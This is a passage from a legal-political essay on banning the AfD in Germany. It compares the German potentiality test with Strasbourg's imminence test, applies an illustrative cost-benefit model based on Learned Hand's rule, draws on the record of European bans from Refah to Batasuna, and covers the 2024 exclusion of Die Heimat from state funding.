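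He also finds Strasbourg inconsistent, because it seemed to allow national authorities a wide margin in the Refah case and only a narrow one in the Batasuna case. A simpler explanation is that the margin is wider for the timing of a ban than for the ban itself. If that is right, Strasbourg would examine a German court's findings about a party's aims quite strictly, but would be more willing to accept the German court's view of when to act.

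For most parties the two tests lead to the same result. Both protect a party like the NPD, and both allow a ban on a party like Refah or one that supports terrorists. They could lead to different results for a peaceful party with, say, 12 per cent of the vote, growing support and no coalition partners. A German court could well find its success possible, while the Strasbourg court would struggle to find that it had a real chance of governing on its own terms. Nobody can confidently predict the Strasbourg court's decision in such a case, particularly as it might defer to the German judges on timing.

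### How strong the AfD is

A group of economists and conservatives founded the AfD in 2013 to oppose the euro. The party has since moved far to the right, and immigration has become its main issue. Schuldt suggests that the AfD's success may explain the NPD's decline. If so, the NPD was too weak to ban partly because a stronger party had taken over its most popular issue.

In the February 2025 federal election, the AfD won 20.8 per cent of the vote, twice its share in 2021, and 152 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag. By then it had more than 50,000 members. Later in 2025, national polls put it at about a quarter of the vote, sometimes ahead of the Christian Democrats, the largest party in the Bundestag.

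The AfD is strongest in the east. In Thuringia it came first in 2024 with 32.8 per cent of the vote, which gave it more than a third of the seats and so the power to block amendments to the state constitution. It won the election in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September 2026, according to the blogger Nichau (2026) in *unerwartet*. That state's parliament has since elected an AfD deputy as its president, with some votes from outside the party (LKZ, *SPD-Forderung an Innenministerkonferenz*, 2026).

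In early December 2026, the same parliament was preparing to elect a minister-president, the head of the state government. Ulrich Siegmund could become the AfD's first minister-president, according to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026).

### The three tests applied

Under the aims-only test of 1956, none of these figures would matter. A court would ask whether the AfD wants to abolish or undermine the free democratic basic order and whether it actively works towards that. The activity requirement would be easy to meet, because the judges in 1956 accepted speeches and training courses and the AfD campaigns all the time, so the case would depend entirely on the party's aims.

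The potentiality test gives a party of the AfD's size very little protection from a ban, because it is hard to imagine a court finding that the party has no chance of achieving its aims. The AfD has many times as many voters and members as the NPD had, leads the opposition in the Bundestag and may soon govern a state.

The German test requires that a party be capable of undermining the democratic order, but not of abolishing it. The AfD's lawyers could reasonably reply that popularity does not give the party the power to abolish democracy. Even an absolute majority in the Bundestag could not lawfully remove the core principles of the constitution, and smaller amendments need two-thirds of both chambers. But an AfD government that wanted to treat some citizens as less than equal could begin with the police, schools and civil service of a single state.

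Imminence is harder to establish. Refah had won about 21 per cent of the vote, but the Strasbourg judges also cited a poll suggesting that it might win 67 per cent at the next general election. In 2025 the AfD won almost the same share of the vote as Refah had, which gave it 24.1 per cent of the seats and left it 164 short of a majority. At the same ratio of votes to seats, it would have needed about 43 per cent of the vote to govern alone. The next regular federal election is not due until early 2029.

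The AfD could also enter the federal government through a coalition, though the other parties in the Bundestag have ruled this out. Parties can quickly abandon such promises, as Refah's opponents did in 1996. But the Strasbourg judges worried most about a party that could govern without compromise, and a coalition partner would have some power to stop the AfD, at least for a while.

Saxony-Anhalt strengthens the argument for imminence but does not settle it. A state government has real power, but the federal authorities can compel it to obey federal law. The European Court of Human Rights has never said whether a hostile party's control of one region poses a sufficient risk to democracy. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was more open to regional threats, accepting that intimidation in a limited area could be enough for a ban.

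Dacar's reading of the Strasbourg cases would protect the AfD almost completely. He thinks a ban would violate the Convention unless the party seeks change by force, however radical its programme. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement, which Schuldt states correctly, that the change itself be compatible with democracy. Still, some of Refah's leaders had hinted at violence, so even the Refah case does not show that Strasbourg would uphold a ban on an entirely peaceful party.

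A German ban would also have harsher consequences than the Turkish one. Only five of Refah's deputies lost their seats, whereas under German election law all the deputies of a banned party lose theirs. The Federal Constitutional Court observed that the Strasbourg court normally finds a ban proportionate once there is a pressing need for it, and identified only two exceptions, both Turkish. But the Strasbourg court has never ruled on the removal of about a quarter of a national parliament's members.

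### Proving what the party wants

The AfD's published programme does not call for a dictatorship, and the party says it accepts the constitution. The dispute is mainly about how the party defines the German people. In the NPD case, the judges held that a state built on an ethnically defined community violates human dignity because it denies equal respect to everyone outside that community. A party may demand less immigration or stricter naturalisation rules, but it may not aim to turn citizens with foreign ancestors into second-class citizens.

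On 2 May 2025 the domestic intelligence service classified the whole AfD as a confirmed right-wing extremist endeavour. It argued that the party's prevailing understanding of the people is based on ancestry and is incompatible with the free democratic basic order. The AfD went to court, and within a week the service agreed not to use the label publicly while the judges considered the party's request for interim relief. The case was still before the administrative court in December 2026, when the service filed its written reasons, according to *Verfassungsschutz begründet AfD-Einstufung vor Gericht* (2026).

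Even if the service wins, its classification will not decide whether the party is banned. The service assesses whether a party is extremist, but an applicant under Article 21 also has to show that the party is systematically working to put its hostile aims into practice. The Constitutional Court would examine the evidence for itself. The classification is useful mainly because the service has collected and sorted the statements that an applicant would need.

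Much of the public debate goes back to a meeting in Potsdam in November 2023. According to CORRECTIV's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, AfD politicians, wealthy business people and right-wing extremists discussed pressing German citizens with a migration background, among others, to leave the country. If the party's leadership adopted such a plan, this would be important evidence of hostile aims. But the meeting was private, and a court would have to decide which of the statements made there count as the party's.

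Several groups of lawyers consider the evidence sufficient. Nichau reports that a legal opinion of 25 June 2026, associated with the civil rights organisation GFF, concludes that the AfD is unconstitutional. In August at least 1,051 jurists signed an open letter accusing the party of violating the principles of human dignity and democracy. They want politicians to start ban proceedings immediately, "before it is too late", according to n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026).

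The number of signatures shows that many lawyers take the case seriously, but it is a poor guide to how the court would decide. Six of the Senate's eight judges must vote for a ban, so three judges with doubts could prevent it.

The AfD's size may make its aims harder to prove, because hostile acts must reflect a basic tendency of the whole party. That is easy to establish for a small, tightly run party, but the AfD has tens of thousands of members and many elected representatives, who do not all say the same thing. Its lawyers would quote the moderates, and the applicants would have to show that the radicals set the party's course and that the moderate statements are marginal or insincere.

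### A ban of only part of the party

In late August 2026 the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, and the minister-president of Baden-Württemberg, Cem Özdemir, called for a legal examination and for proceedings against the AfD as soon as possible. They did not expect a ban of the whole party, according to n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026).

German law allows the court to confine its finding to a legally or organisationally independent part of a party, such as a state branch. The intelligence services of several states, including Thuringia and Saxony-Anhalt, have classified the AfD's branches there as confirmed extremist. An applicant could concentrate on those branches without having to prove that the most radical speakers represent the whole party.

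A narrower ban would also leave most of the AfD's voters with their representatives, which would make it easier to defend as proportionate in Strasbourg. But the branches with the clearest evidence against them are also among the most successful. If the court dissolved the branch in Saxony-Anhalt, it would remove the winner of the latest election there, while the rest of the party could campaign against the ban as unjust. Former members might join other branches or found a new party, and the authorities would then have to prove that either was an illegal substitute for the banned branch.

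The judges have also never explained how they would assess the potential of a single branch. They might ask whether it could damage democracy in its own state or whether it contributes to a threat to the whole country. The eastern branches would probably meet either test, but the result for a small western branch could depend on which test the judges chose.

### Whether a ban could still be carried out

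The Bundestag needs a majority of 316 votes to apply for a ban on the AfD. The Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left Party won 269 seats between them in 2025, so they could hardly pass an application without Christian Democratic votes.

The discussions among the states therefore matter, because the states could apply for a ban through the Bundesrat. Before the interior ministers met in Hamburg in early December 2026, Social Democrats from three states cited a party resolution and called for action against the AfD, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *SPD-Ressortchefs fordern Prüfung von AfD-Verbot* (2026). Märkische Oderzeitung's *Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe soll AfD-Verbot prüfen* (2026) reported that the proposal before the meeting was for a federal-state working group to examine a ban.

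Gordon Schnieder, a Christian Democrat from Rhineland-Palatinate, also backed a federal-state working group on an AfD ban, according to *Schnieder will Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe zu AfD-Verbot* (2026). The minister-presidents were due to meet on 10 December. Baden-Württemberg had agreed to take part in an examination, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Antrag für Arbeitsgruppe* (2026). Support for an examination now extends beyond the parties of the left, though an examination does not commit anyone to applying for a ban. Alice Weidel, one of the AfD's leaders, expects an application in 2027, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *AfD-Parteichefin Alice Weidel rechnet 2027 mit Verbotsantrag* (2026).

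Preparing a sound application takes time. After the first application against the NPD failed in 2003, the Federal Constitutional Court set strict rules on informants. The state may not have any in a party's leadership during proceedings, and it may not rest its case mainly on material that informants helped to write. Nor may it use surveillance to learn the party's legal strategy. The authorities would have to withdraw their sources from the AfD's leadership and check where their evidence came from. The demand for immediate proceedings therefore cannot be taken entirely literally, since a hasty application could fail for the same reason as the one in 2003.

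Waiting is also risky. An AfD interior minister from Saxony-Anhalt could be sitting in the interior ministers' conference by the spring of 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bei der IMK steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026). The state's intelligence service belongs to its interior ministry, so the minister could oversee officials who had collected evidence against the party, and might learn what other states were planning. An AfD-led government would also control four of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat, too few to block an application but enough to make the majority a little harder to reach.

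The length of the proceedings is a bigger problem. If somebody applied in early 2027 and the court needed just over three years, as it did for the NPD, it would rule in 2030, after the next federal election. The judges would have to assess the party as it was in 2030. By then it might have lost much of its support or entered the federal government.

Supporters of early action can fairly say that this is what the German judges feared when they refused to require a concrete danger. The AfD may have met the potentiality requirement years ago, when a ban would have been easier to enforce. In 2017, for instance, it first entered the Bundestag, with 12.6 per cent of the vote. But the evidence about its aims was weaker then, and a court might well have rejected an application to ban it.

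### The case against applying

The most practical objection is that the application might fail. A judgment that the AfD is not unconstitutional would let the party claim the court's approval, even if the judges had only found the evidence insufficient. The German jurist H. Klein, whom Schuldt cites, warns that an unsuccessful application can become a political triumph for the party. The NPD was too small to gain much from its victory in 2017, but the AfD could use one in its election campaigns for years.

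A successful application would also be troubling, because it would deprive more than ten million voters of their chosen party, and many of them presumably do not want to abolish democracy. *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* cites the jurist Jörn Ipsen, who points out that banning a party already in parliament will look like removing an unwelcome competitor. The politicians who would have to apply for the ban belong to parties that are losing votes to the AfD, so they would benefit from it even if their motives were sincere.

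Public opinion gives some weight to this objection. CORRECTIV reports that in an online survey by the polling company INSA in late May 2026, 47 per cent of respondents opposed a ban, 38 per cent supported one and 15 per cent were undecided. A ban on a large party depends on people accepting it. Still, a constitutional court should not decide by opinion poll, and rights would be worth little if a majority could vote them away. The survey came before the election in Saxony-Anhalt, which may have changed some minds in either direction.

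Opponents can add that the danger is not yet great enough. The AfD cannot govern Germany alone, and any state government it leads will have to answer to independent courts. The party might also lose support while in office. But a period in office may reveal little about its intentions. Refah behaved cautiously during its year in government, and the judges and the dissenters could not agree on what that proved. If the AfD governed Saxony-Anhalt moderately, it would be similarly unclear what the party would do with a majority in Berlin.

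Supporters of proceedings reply that politicians would only be applying for a ban, which the Constitutional Court alone can impose and may refuse. Ipsen, despite his concern about competitors, assumes that the federal government has a duty to apply once it has gathered enough evidence. The Court took the opposite view in 1956 and left the decision to the government's political discretion. A duty would require the government to apply however popular the AfD is, while discretion would let politicians also consider how a ban would affect the country.

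Nobody can know how strong the case is without examining the evidence, so doubts about proof are a reason to examine it before applying rather than a reason to refuse. A working group could reduce those doubts. The suspicion of self-interest is harder to remove. It would have been weaker when the AfD was small, and it will grow with each election the party wins.

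## What it costs to act too early and too late

The dispute over the AfD depends on guesses about how likely the party is to destroy democracy, how well a ban would work and how much harm the ban itself would do. Politicians and judges usually combine such guesses by instinct. In 1950 an American judge tried to write a rule for combining them, and a simple model based on it shows which guesses matter most. The bans European states imposed since 1945 provide some evidence on these questions, but less than either side in the German debate needs.

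### Judge Hand's rule

Eugene Dennis and ten other leaders of the American Communist Party appealed against their convictions under the Smith Act, a 1940 law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the older "clear and present danger" test made such Cold War prosecutions awkward, because few if any Communist sympathisers were calling for imminent violence.

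In *United States v. Dennis et al*, Judge Learned Hand (1950) upheld the convictions and wrote that courts must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies restricting speech as far as necessary to avoid the danger. Under this test, a small chance of a terrible outcome can count as much as a large chance of a moderately bad one.

Hand deliberately wrote "improbability" instead of "remoteness". He argued that if two disasters are equally likely, it is irrational to prevent the immediate one and accept the later one, unless we are indifferent to the people who come after us. He thought a long delay matters only because public debate may weaken a movement in the meantime and forecasts are less reliable over longer periods. He treated the conspiracy's imminence as a question of probability, much as the Strasbourg judges did with Refah half a century later.

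He also accepted that courts applying his rule would sometimes allow speech they should forbid and forbid speech they should allow. He thought they could not escape that responsibility by refusing to choose.

The weakest part of the opinion is Hand's estimate of the danger. He pointed to the power of the Soviet Union, the Communist parties of Western Europe and the Berlin blockade, and wrote that he could hardly imagine a more probable danger short of the eve of war. These facts made war with the Soviet Union more likely, but they are much weaker evidence that a party with thousands of members could overthrow the American government, even in wartime.

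The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four of the eight justices who took part, adopted Hand's rule word for word. He added that the government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". He also rejected probability of success as the criterion, which is strange because Hand's rule discounts the evil by its improbability.

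The two statements are compatible if the evil includes the attempt as well as its success. Vinson reasoned that even a doomed uprising does physical and political damage to a country. That is true, but an anti-democratic party that campaigns peacefully and loses does far less harm. Most of the danger from a peaceful party of this kind is that it might win, so its chances of success have to matter.

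The Supreme Court has since adopted the much stricter *Brandenburg* test for political speech. Hand's rule is still useful for thinking about party bans, because it makes people say how likely they think the danger is and how bad it would be.

### A model with invented numbers

The model that follows is only an illustration. Let p be the chance that a group will destroy democracy if the state leaves it alone, L the loss if it does, C the cost of a ban, and e the chance that a ban stops a group that would otherwise have succeeded. The cost includes the members' lost freedom, the voters' lost choice and any backlash. On average, a ban prevents a loss of p × e × L, so it is worthwhile if

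p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (e × L).

Hand's rule already contains p, L and C, but not the chance that the ban works. Adding that chance is important because a ban that always failed would be pointless, however dangerous the group.

Suppose that a ban does 1 unit of harm, that the end of democracy does 50, and that a ban works 80 per cent of the time. Banning a group then prevents more harm than it does if the group's chance of destroying democracy is above 1 / (0.8 × 50), or 2.5 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, the ban prevents an average of 4 units of harm, for a net gain of 3. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the ban prevents an average of 0.4 units, which is less than the harm it does.

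The state can also wait until it knows whether the group is dangerous, and ban it only if it is. If the chance of danger is 10 per cent, the state will need no ban nine times out of ten. In the remaining case it loses 1 by imposing a ban that may by then be less likely to work. Waiting is worth 0.1 × (50e − 1), where e is now the chance that the later ban works. If that chance is still 80 per cent, waiting is worth 3.9, which is better than acting now. If it has fallen to 50 per cent, waiting is worth only 2.4, which is worse. Waiting and acting now are equally good at 62 per cent.

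This break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. In each row of the table below, everything not mentioned stays as in the original example.

| Assumption | How often the later ban must work for waiting to be better |
|---|---|
| Original example | more than 62% |
| The group has a 5% chance of destroying democracy | more than 42% |
| The group has a 30% chance of destroying democracy | more than 75% |
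| The later ban costs 5 instead of 1 | more than 70% |
| The later ban costs 10 instead of 1 | more than 80% |
| The later court misses a fifth of dangerous groups and bans a tenth of harmless ones | more than 79% |

Waiting is most attractive when the danger is unlikely, because the state avoids many unnecessary bans. It becomes less attractive as the danger grows or a later ban becomes harder to impose.

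The last row most weakens the case for waiting. The original example assumes that a court that waits will know for certain whether a group is dangerous. If the later court is even moderately inaccurate, nearly all the advantage of waiting disappears, mainly because the court misses some of the groups that go on to destroy democracy. Real courts may well do worse, as the disagreement over Refah's year in government suggests. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether the evidence will improve.

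### Backlash and the timing of a ban

The model also helps with an example in Molier and Rijpkema's *Germany’s New Militant Democracy Regime*, in which an isolated party holds 15 of 100 seats. The low risk to democracy is a reason to act at one time, and the fear of backlash is a reason to act at another.

In the model, backlash makes a later ban more harmful and less likely to work. Suppose a later ban would do 10 units of harm and work only half the time. If p, the chance that the party destroys democracy, is 10 per cent, banning it now has a net benefit of 3, compared with 1.5 for waiting. If p is 2 per cent, banning it now does slightly more harm than good, while waiting still has a net benefit of 0.3.

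The fear of a later backlash can therefore be the deciding reason for an early ban, but only if the party is already dangerous enough to justify one, because a state can also avoid the backlash by never banning the party. People easily forget this when they argue that a ban must come soon because it will be much harder later.

A late ban also does harm beyond unrest. Uwe Volkmann, a German constitutional lawyer, writes in MIP's *Das Parteiverbot in Deutschland und Europa* (2024) that banning a party supported by a third or a quarter of voters leaves a two-thirds or three-quarters democracy. He thinks such a ban can work politically only if all the democratic parties and the main institutions of society support it. He adds that the voters' sense of being unrepresented does not disappear with the party that exploited it. On this view, C grows roughly with the party's support, even without unrest.

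### When the possible loss is enormous

The figure of 50 is arbitrary, and many people would say that the end of democracy is far more than fifty times as bad as a party ban. Vinson called protection against armed overthrow a society's "ultimate value". If the loss is 1,000 instead of 50, the threshold falls from 2.5 per cent to one in 800. If the loss is a million, it falls to one in 800,000.

Nobody can tell such small chances from zero. An official who can persuade a court that the outcome would be terrible enough could therefore use almost any suspicion to justify a ban. With a threshold of one in 800, a state might ban 799 harmless groups for each dangerous one and, according to the formula, the benefit would still equal the harm.

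The German court requires specific and weighty indications that a party could succeed before banning it. The gravity of the outcome cannot make up for missing evidence, because it would be a catastrophe if any party that wants to abolish democracy succeeded. Under this rule, the court will sometimes spare a small party that later grows without warning. But if nothing distinguishes that party from hundreds of others, the court could catch it only by banning them all.

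There is also an answer within the model. A ban can itself help to end democracy, for instance if a government gets used to removing its rivals, or if the threatened party takes revenge on the courts. If each ban carries a chance q of such an outcome, its cost is C + qL, and the threshold becomes

p > C / (e × L) + q / e.

However large the loss, the threshold now never falls below q / e. If q is 1 per cent and a ban works 80 per cent of the time, the state should never ban a group whose chance of destroying democracy is below 1.25 per cent. Anyone who thinks the survival of democracy outweighs everything else must give the same weight to the ways a ban could endanger it.

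This answer is less reliable in practice than the evidence requirement, because nobody can measure q precisely either, and a government that wants a ban will assume q is zero. But the answer shows that the formula favours bans so strongly only because it leaves out half the danger.

### Which parties European states have banned

Nobody has measured how likely banned parties were to destroy democracy. The nearest substitute is a record of the parties that states banned. *Mapping ‘Militant Democracy’*, by Bourne and Casal Bértoa, surveys 37 European democracies from 1945 to 2015, using earlier research, court cases and correspondence with experts and ministries.

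They found that 20 of the 37 had banned at least one party, one more than Hogan counted. They recorded 52 bans, 16 of them Turkish. They left out the French bans, whose number they could not verify, and counted each banned successor party separately.

Half of the 52 bans targeted minor parties that could win at most one or two per cent of the vote. Excluding Turkey, the share was 38 per cent. About a quarter targeted parties with enough support to affect elections or the formation of governments, such as Refah and the SRP, which had won 11 per cent in Lower Saxony in 1951. Another seven targeted former ruling parties, such as the fascists in Italy after the war and the Communists in Latvia in 1991.

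States have therefore often banned parties that had almost no chance of winning power. Those bans were not necessarily all premature. Sinn Féin was a minor party when Northern Ireland banned it in 1956, but it had links to an armed group. Other bans aimed to keep racism out of politics and had little to do with fear of a takeover. Still, if the only aim was to stop parties from winning elections and then abolishing democracy, many of these bans were probably unnecessary.

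The record is less useful on late action. Bourne and Casal Bértoa counted only completed bans, so they left out failed applications and cases in which a state should have acted but never did. Their survey covers European democracies since 1945, so it also excludes the Weimar Republic, the example that most worries supporters of early bans.

The survey does give some idea of where the power to ban parties is most open to abuse. Of the 52 bans, 23 came from what the two political scientists call incomplete democracies, which hold fairly free elections but protect civil liberties poorly or shut some groups out of politics. Another 19 came from established democracies and ten from new ones. Turkey accounts for most of the bans in incomplete democracies, and most such states in the survey had never banned a party. But in Turkey, which banned parties more often than any other country, the courts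 and the army were also political actors.

### The costs of the two errors

Botelho and Garoupa (2023), in *Regulating Parties by Constitutional Rules in Liberal Democracies*, also see party regulation as a choice between two errors. They call it a false positive when a state tolerates an anti-democratic party and a false negative when it bans a democratic one, which is confusing because most people would use the terms the other way round.

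They argue that wrongly banning a democratic party is the worse error in a liberal democracy. Most tolerated extremist parties never come close to power, so tolerating one can do less harm on average than banning it, even in a model where the end of democracy is fifty times as bad as a ban. In the example above, tolerating a party with a 1 per cent chance of destroying democracy does an average harm of 0.5, half that of a ban.

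If wrongful bans are the worse error, a state should let parties form freely and act against them only in response to what they do. To see whether democracies do this, Botelho and Garoupa asked legal experts eleven questions about the rules in 37 countries as of 2021. Only 8 per cent of the countries had a court check whether a party was constitutional before registering it, while 76 per cent could sanction or ban a party for anti-democratic activities. Countries with higher freedom scores tended to regulate parties less.

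These results fit the theory, but they do not show that the rules work. The sample was not random, and light regulation may as easily be a result of political freedom as a cause of it. The survey also measured only rules, so it cannot show how often any country banned the wrong party.

A more basic problem is that the two scholars divide parties only into democratic and anti-democratic ones. The NPD was anti-democratic, so they would have to count a ban on it as correct, even though the party was too weak to achieve its aims. Their theory therefore does not treat premature action, in the sense that matters for the German and Strasbourg tests, as an error.

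### Whether banned parties stay away

Much of the uncertainty about bans concerns whether they work. Supporters of a banned party can found a new one, join an existing one or turn to violence.

Turkey's pro-Kurdish parties are the clearest example of new parties replacing banned ones. The Turkish Constitutional Court closed several of them in 1993 and 1994. HADEP then won around 4 per cent of the vote in 1995 and 1999, and the court closed it in 2003. According to Bourne and Casal Bértoa, HADEP's successor, the DTP, again won around 4 per cent in 2007, and the court closed it too. The bans may have prevented the movement from growing, but they did not eliminate its support.

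In Spain, Herri Batasuna and its successors regularly won between 10 and 18 per cent of the vote in Basque elections from 1980 to 2005, including one held two years after the 2003 ban. The authorities dissolved two more parties in 2008 and another in 2009, and refused to register a new one, Sortu, until the Constitutional Court overruled them in 2012. A state that bans a party with a loyal following may have to go on banning its replacements for years.

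The Spanish ban was meant to weaken ETA more than to reduce the separatist vote. ETA kept killing people after 2003, but in October 2011 it announced a permanent end to its armed campaign. The ban may have helped by forcing Basque separatists to choose between violence and a place in politics, but the evidence is equally consistent with the view that arrests and declining public support would have ended the campaign anyway. At least the ban did not produce the lasting increase in violence that critics of party bans often fear.

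Hogan reports that the political scientist Tim Bale reached a similar conclusion, finding that bans in Turkey, Belgium and Spain had no negative effects. This is some reassurance about late bans, since the parties in all three countries had considerable support. But three countries are a small sample, and Belgium's ban was unusual. Belgian courts found in 2004 that the far-right Flemish Block had broken the law against racism, and the party dissolved itself and reappeared under a new name. Bale also published his study in 2007, so it could not cover Turkish prosecutors' attempt a year later to close the party that had grown out of Refah.

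### From Refah to the AKP

By the time the Turkish Constitutional Court dissolved Refah in January 1998, the party's politicians had already founded a replacement, the Virtue Party, which won about 15 per cent of the vote in 1999. The court banned it in 2001 for anti-secular activities. That year Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a former Refah mayor of Istanbul, founded the Justice and Development Party (AKP) with his allies.

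Erdoğan had meanwhile served several months in prison for reciting a poem that a court considered an incitement to religious hatred, and had been barred from politics. In the same issue of MIP, Andrew O'Donohue and Cem Tecimer cite the view that this punishment made him more popular with religious voters, who saw him as someone the state wanted to silence.

In 2002, less than five years after Refah's dissolution, its political heir, the AKP, won 34 per cent of the vote, far more than Refah ever had in a general election. Because of the 10 per cent threshold, this gave the AKP nearly 66 per cent of the seats, so it could govern without the coalition partner Refah had needed.

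The ban on Refah failed to keep the movement out of power. Defenders of the ban can reply that it changed the movement. The AKP called itself "conservative democratic" and avoided the Islamist label, and its founders may have learned from the bans to drop the aims that had alarmed the judges. But they could also have learned to hide those aims, or have moderated because they wanted more votes.

Later events do not settle whether Turkey was right to ban Refah in 1998. Botelho and Garoupa list Turkey among the states where governments have weakened democracy by concentrating power in the executive. Critics of bans will say that banning Refah did not save Turkish democracy, and supporters will say that the judges were right about the party's politicians. But the judges feared religious law and a plurality of legal systems, and the main damage to Turkish democracy has been of a different kind,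 so their forecast was less accurate than the later decline makes it seem.

### The failed case of 2008

In March 2008 prosecutors asked the Turkish Constitutional Court to close the AKP. By then the party had won 42 per cent of the vote in the 2004 local elections and 46.6 per cent in the July 2007 general election, and parliament had elected its candidate, Abdullah Gül, as president.

The prosecutors' evidence was poor. They relied partly on newspaper interviews with Erdoğan. In one, he said that Turkey could show how Islam and democracy can coexist. In another, he said that he was not secular as a person but was responsible for protecting the secular order. It is hard to read either remark as a plan to abolish democracy.

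The court came within one vote of banning the AKP anyway. Ten of its eleven judges voted to cut the party's state funding because they found it had become a centre of anti-secular activities.

O'Donohue and Tecimer argue in MIP that the case backfired by convincing the AKP that it had to tame a hostile judiciary and allowing Erdoğan to present this as a defence of democracy. In a referendum the government held in 2010, 58 per cent of voters approved constitutional changes that increased civilian oversight of the army. The changes also enlarged the Constitutional Court and the board responsible for judges and prosecutors, which gave elected politicians more influence over appointments.

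The AKP might have wanted more control over the courts anyway, and some of the changes could be defended on their merits. Turkish courts had closed many parties, and the army had helped force out an elected government in 1997. But the closure case gave the government a strong argument for changing the courts, and made it easier for voters to believe that weakening the judges would strengthen democracy. The attempt to protect democracy gave a powerful party both a reason and an excuse to weaken an institution that might later have restrained it, which is the kind of danger q stands for in the model.

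The two scholars blame the timing as well as the evidence, since the prosecutors waited until three election victories had given the AKP legitimacy. But no date would have been right, because the prosecutors never had good evidence. In 2002 the case would have been even weaker, as the AKP was a new party with no record in government.

### Vague thresholds and weak courts

The possibility of a ban may also change how parties behave before anyone applies for one. Hogan argues that a vague threshold deters them more than a clear one. Under the imminence test, an anti-democratic party can estimate from its votes and members roughly when it could be banned, and stay just below that point while making its ideas seem normal. Under the potentiality test, that point is much harder to estimate, and people tend to be cautious when they cannot calculate a risk.

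The potentiality test also makes it dangerous for a party to exaggerate its strength. Extremist groups often overstate their membership to look important, and such claims could now help an applicant show that success is possible. Hogan expects such parties to stay small, or at least appear small.

If this is right, the state gets some of the benefit of a ban without its drawbacks. In the model, p falls before the state acts. But the evidence comes mostly from general research on how people and institutions respond to risk. Hogan did not test whether any party changed its behaviour after 2017. He mentions that the AfD has repeatedly distanced itself from the NPD, which may be a sign of deterrence, though a party that wants moderate voters would do the same.

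Deterrence could also make the evidence worse. A party that fears a ban may give up its hostile aims, or it may just stop talking about them. The party would then seem safer but be harder to judge, and a court that ruled later would make more mistakes, which would reduce the value of waiting.

Hogan worries most that a vague threshold also gives a government more room to attack its rivals. Because a potentiality test covers more distant and hypothetical outcomes than an imminence test, an applicant can plausibly use it against more parties. He thinks Germany can take this risk because its Constitutional Court is independent and widely trusted, and because the ban clause protects only a narrow set of principles. Volkmann's account in MIP partly supports him, since Volkmann does not think German politicians have used their power to apply for bans irresponsibly, except perhaps against the KPD.

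The Netherlands shows why the scope of the protected principles matters. Dutch courts may dissolve an organisation whose activities are contrary to "public order", a rule that also covers criminal organisations. In 1998 a court used it to dissolve a racist party, Centre Party '86, without discussing whether the party was anti-democratic. If judges combined such a broad rule with a potentiality test, they could ban parties that were no threat to democracy, and many harmless groups would have reason to be cautious.

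Hogan therefore recommends the imminence test for countries with weaker courts or broader rules. This fits the model, since a higher chance of abuse raises the threshold at which a ban makes sense. The test would also make those countries slower to stop a dangerous party, and weak institutions are the easiest for such a party to destroy. Hogan accepts this drawback because he thinks courts should protect democracy only as a last resort.

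But a stricter test does not help much if the judges who apply it are partisan. Turkey was already subject to Strasbourg's imminence test when its Constitutional Court closed HADEP, and the party waited seven years for Strasbourg to find the ban unlawful. A wrongly banned party may eventually win in Strasbourg under a strict test, but it will still have missed any elections held in the meantime.

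## Measures short of a party ban

A mistaken ban does so much harm because it takes away a party's organisation, assets and place on the ballot at once. If a state could start with a milder measure, it could act while a hostile party was still small and ban it only if it grew anyway. German legislators had this in mind in 2017, when they created what they called graduated sanctions against parties. Other countries have barred candidates, and Romania annulled an election.

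The model of error costs shows when a milder measure makes sense. In the original example, a ban was worthwhile if a group's chance of destroying democracy was above 2.5 per cent. Suppose that cutting a party's funding does a tenth as much harm as a ban but stops a dangerous group 20 per cent of the time instead of 80. The cut is then worthwhile above 1 per cent and better than a ban up to 3 per cent. If the cut works only 4 per cent of the time, it is never the best choice, so a mild measure justifies earlier action only if it is also reasonably effective.

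### A change of verb

After Germany's highest court found the NPD hostile to the constitution in 2017, the authorities still had to treat it like any other party. A town could not, for example, refuse it the use of a public hall. According to *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime*, the party received €1.3 million in state funding in 2015, while the government was spending €104.5 million a year to combat views like the NPD's.

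Maurer and Spahr recount in *Die Anwendbarkeit von Art. 21 Abs. 3 GG auf große Parteien* that the judges described Article 21 as allowing only a ban, but mentioned that parliament could amend the constitution to permit lesser sanctions, such as reducing or ending a party's public funding. Parliament passed such an amendment within six months.

The new third paragraph of Article 21 copies almost all the conditions for a ban but changes the verb. A party can be banned if it is out to abolish or undermine the free democratic basic order (*darauf ausgehen*), and it loses its funding if it is merely oriented towards doing so (*darauf ausgerichtet*). The two expressions are close in everyday German. The legislators changed the wording because the court had just read the potentiality requirement into *darauf ausgehen*, and they wanted to leave that requirement out.

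If the court finds that a party meets the conditions, it loses its state funding for six years, along with the tax benefits for itself and its donors. The institutions that applied can ask for another six years. The court now uses a version of its aims-only test of 1956 to decide whether a hostile party gets public money, and the potentiality test to decide whether to ban it.

### The ruling against Die Heimat

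In 2019 the Bundestag, the Bundesrat and the federal government applied to have the NPD, which later renamed itself Die Heimat ("The Homeland"), excluded from state funding. The Federal Constitutional Court unanimously excluded the party for six years on 23 January 2024. *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2024) sets out what the applicants had to prove.

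The applicants had to show that the party's aims were still hostile. The judges started from their 2017 findings and found no sign that the party had changed. It still stood by essential parts of its 2010 manifesto and still wanted to reserve political rights for an ethnically defined people. The applicants also had to show significant and planned action against the free democratic basic order, but not that the party might succeed.

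The party would have had an even better defence than in 2017 if its chances of success had mattered. Its membership had fallen to 3,199 by the end of 2020, and it won 0.1 per cent of the vote at the 2021 federal election. It had begun to turn itself from an election party into a "patriotic NGO". The judges saw this as an attempt to adapt to failure rather than a sign that the party had given up. It still had regional branches and a youth wing, ran campaigns, recruited on social media and kept in touch with other right-wing extremists.

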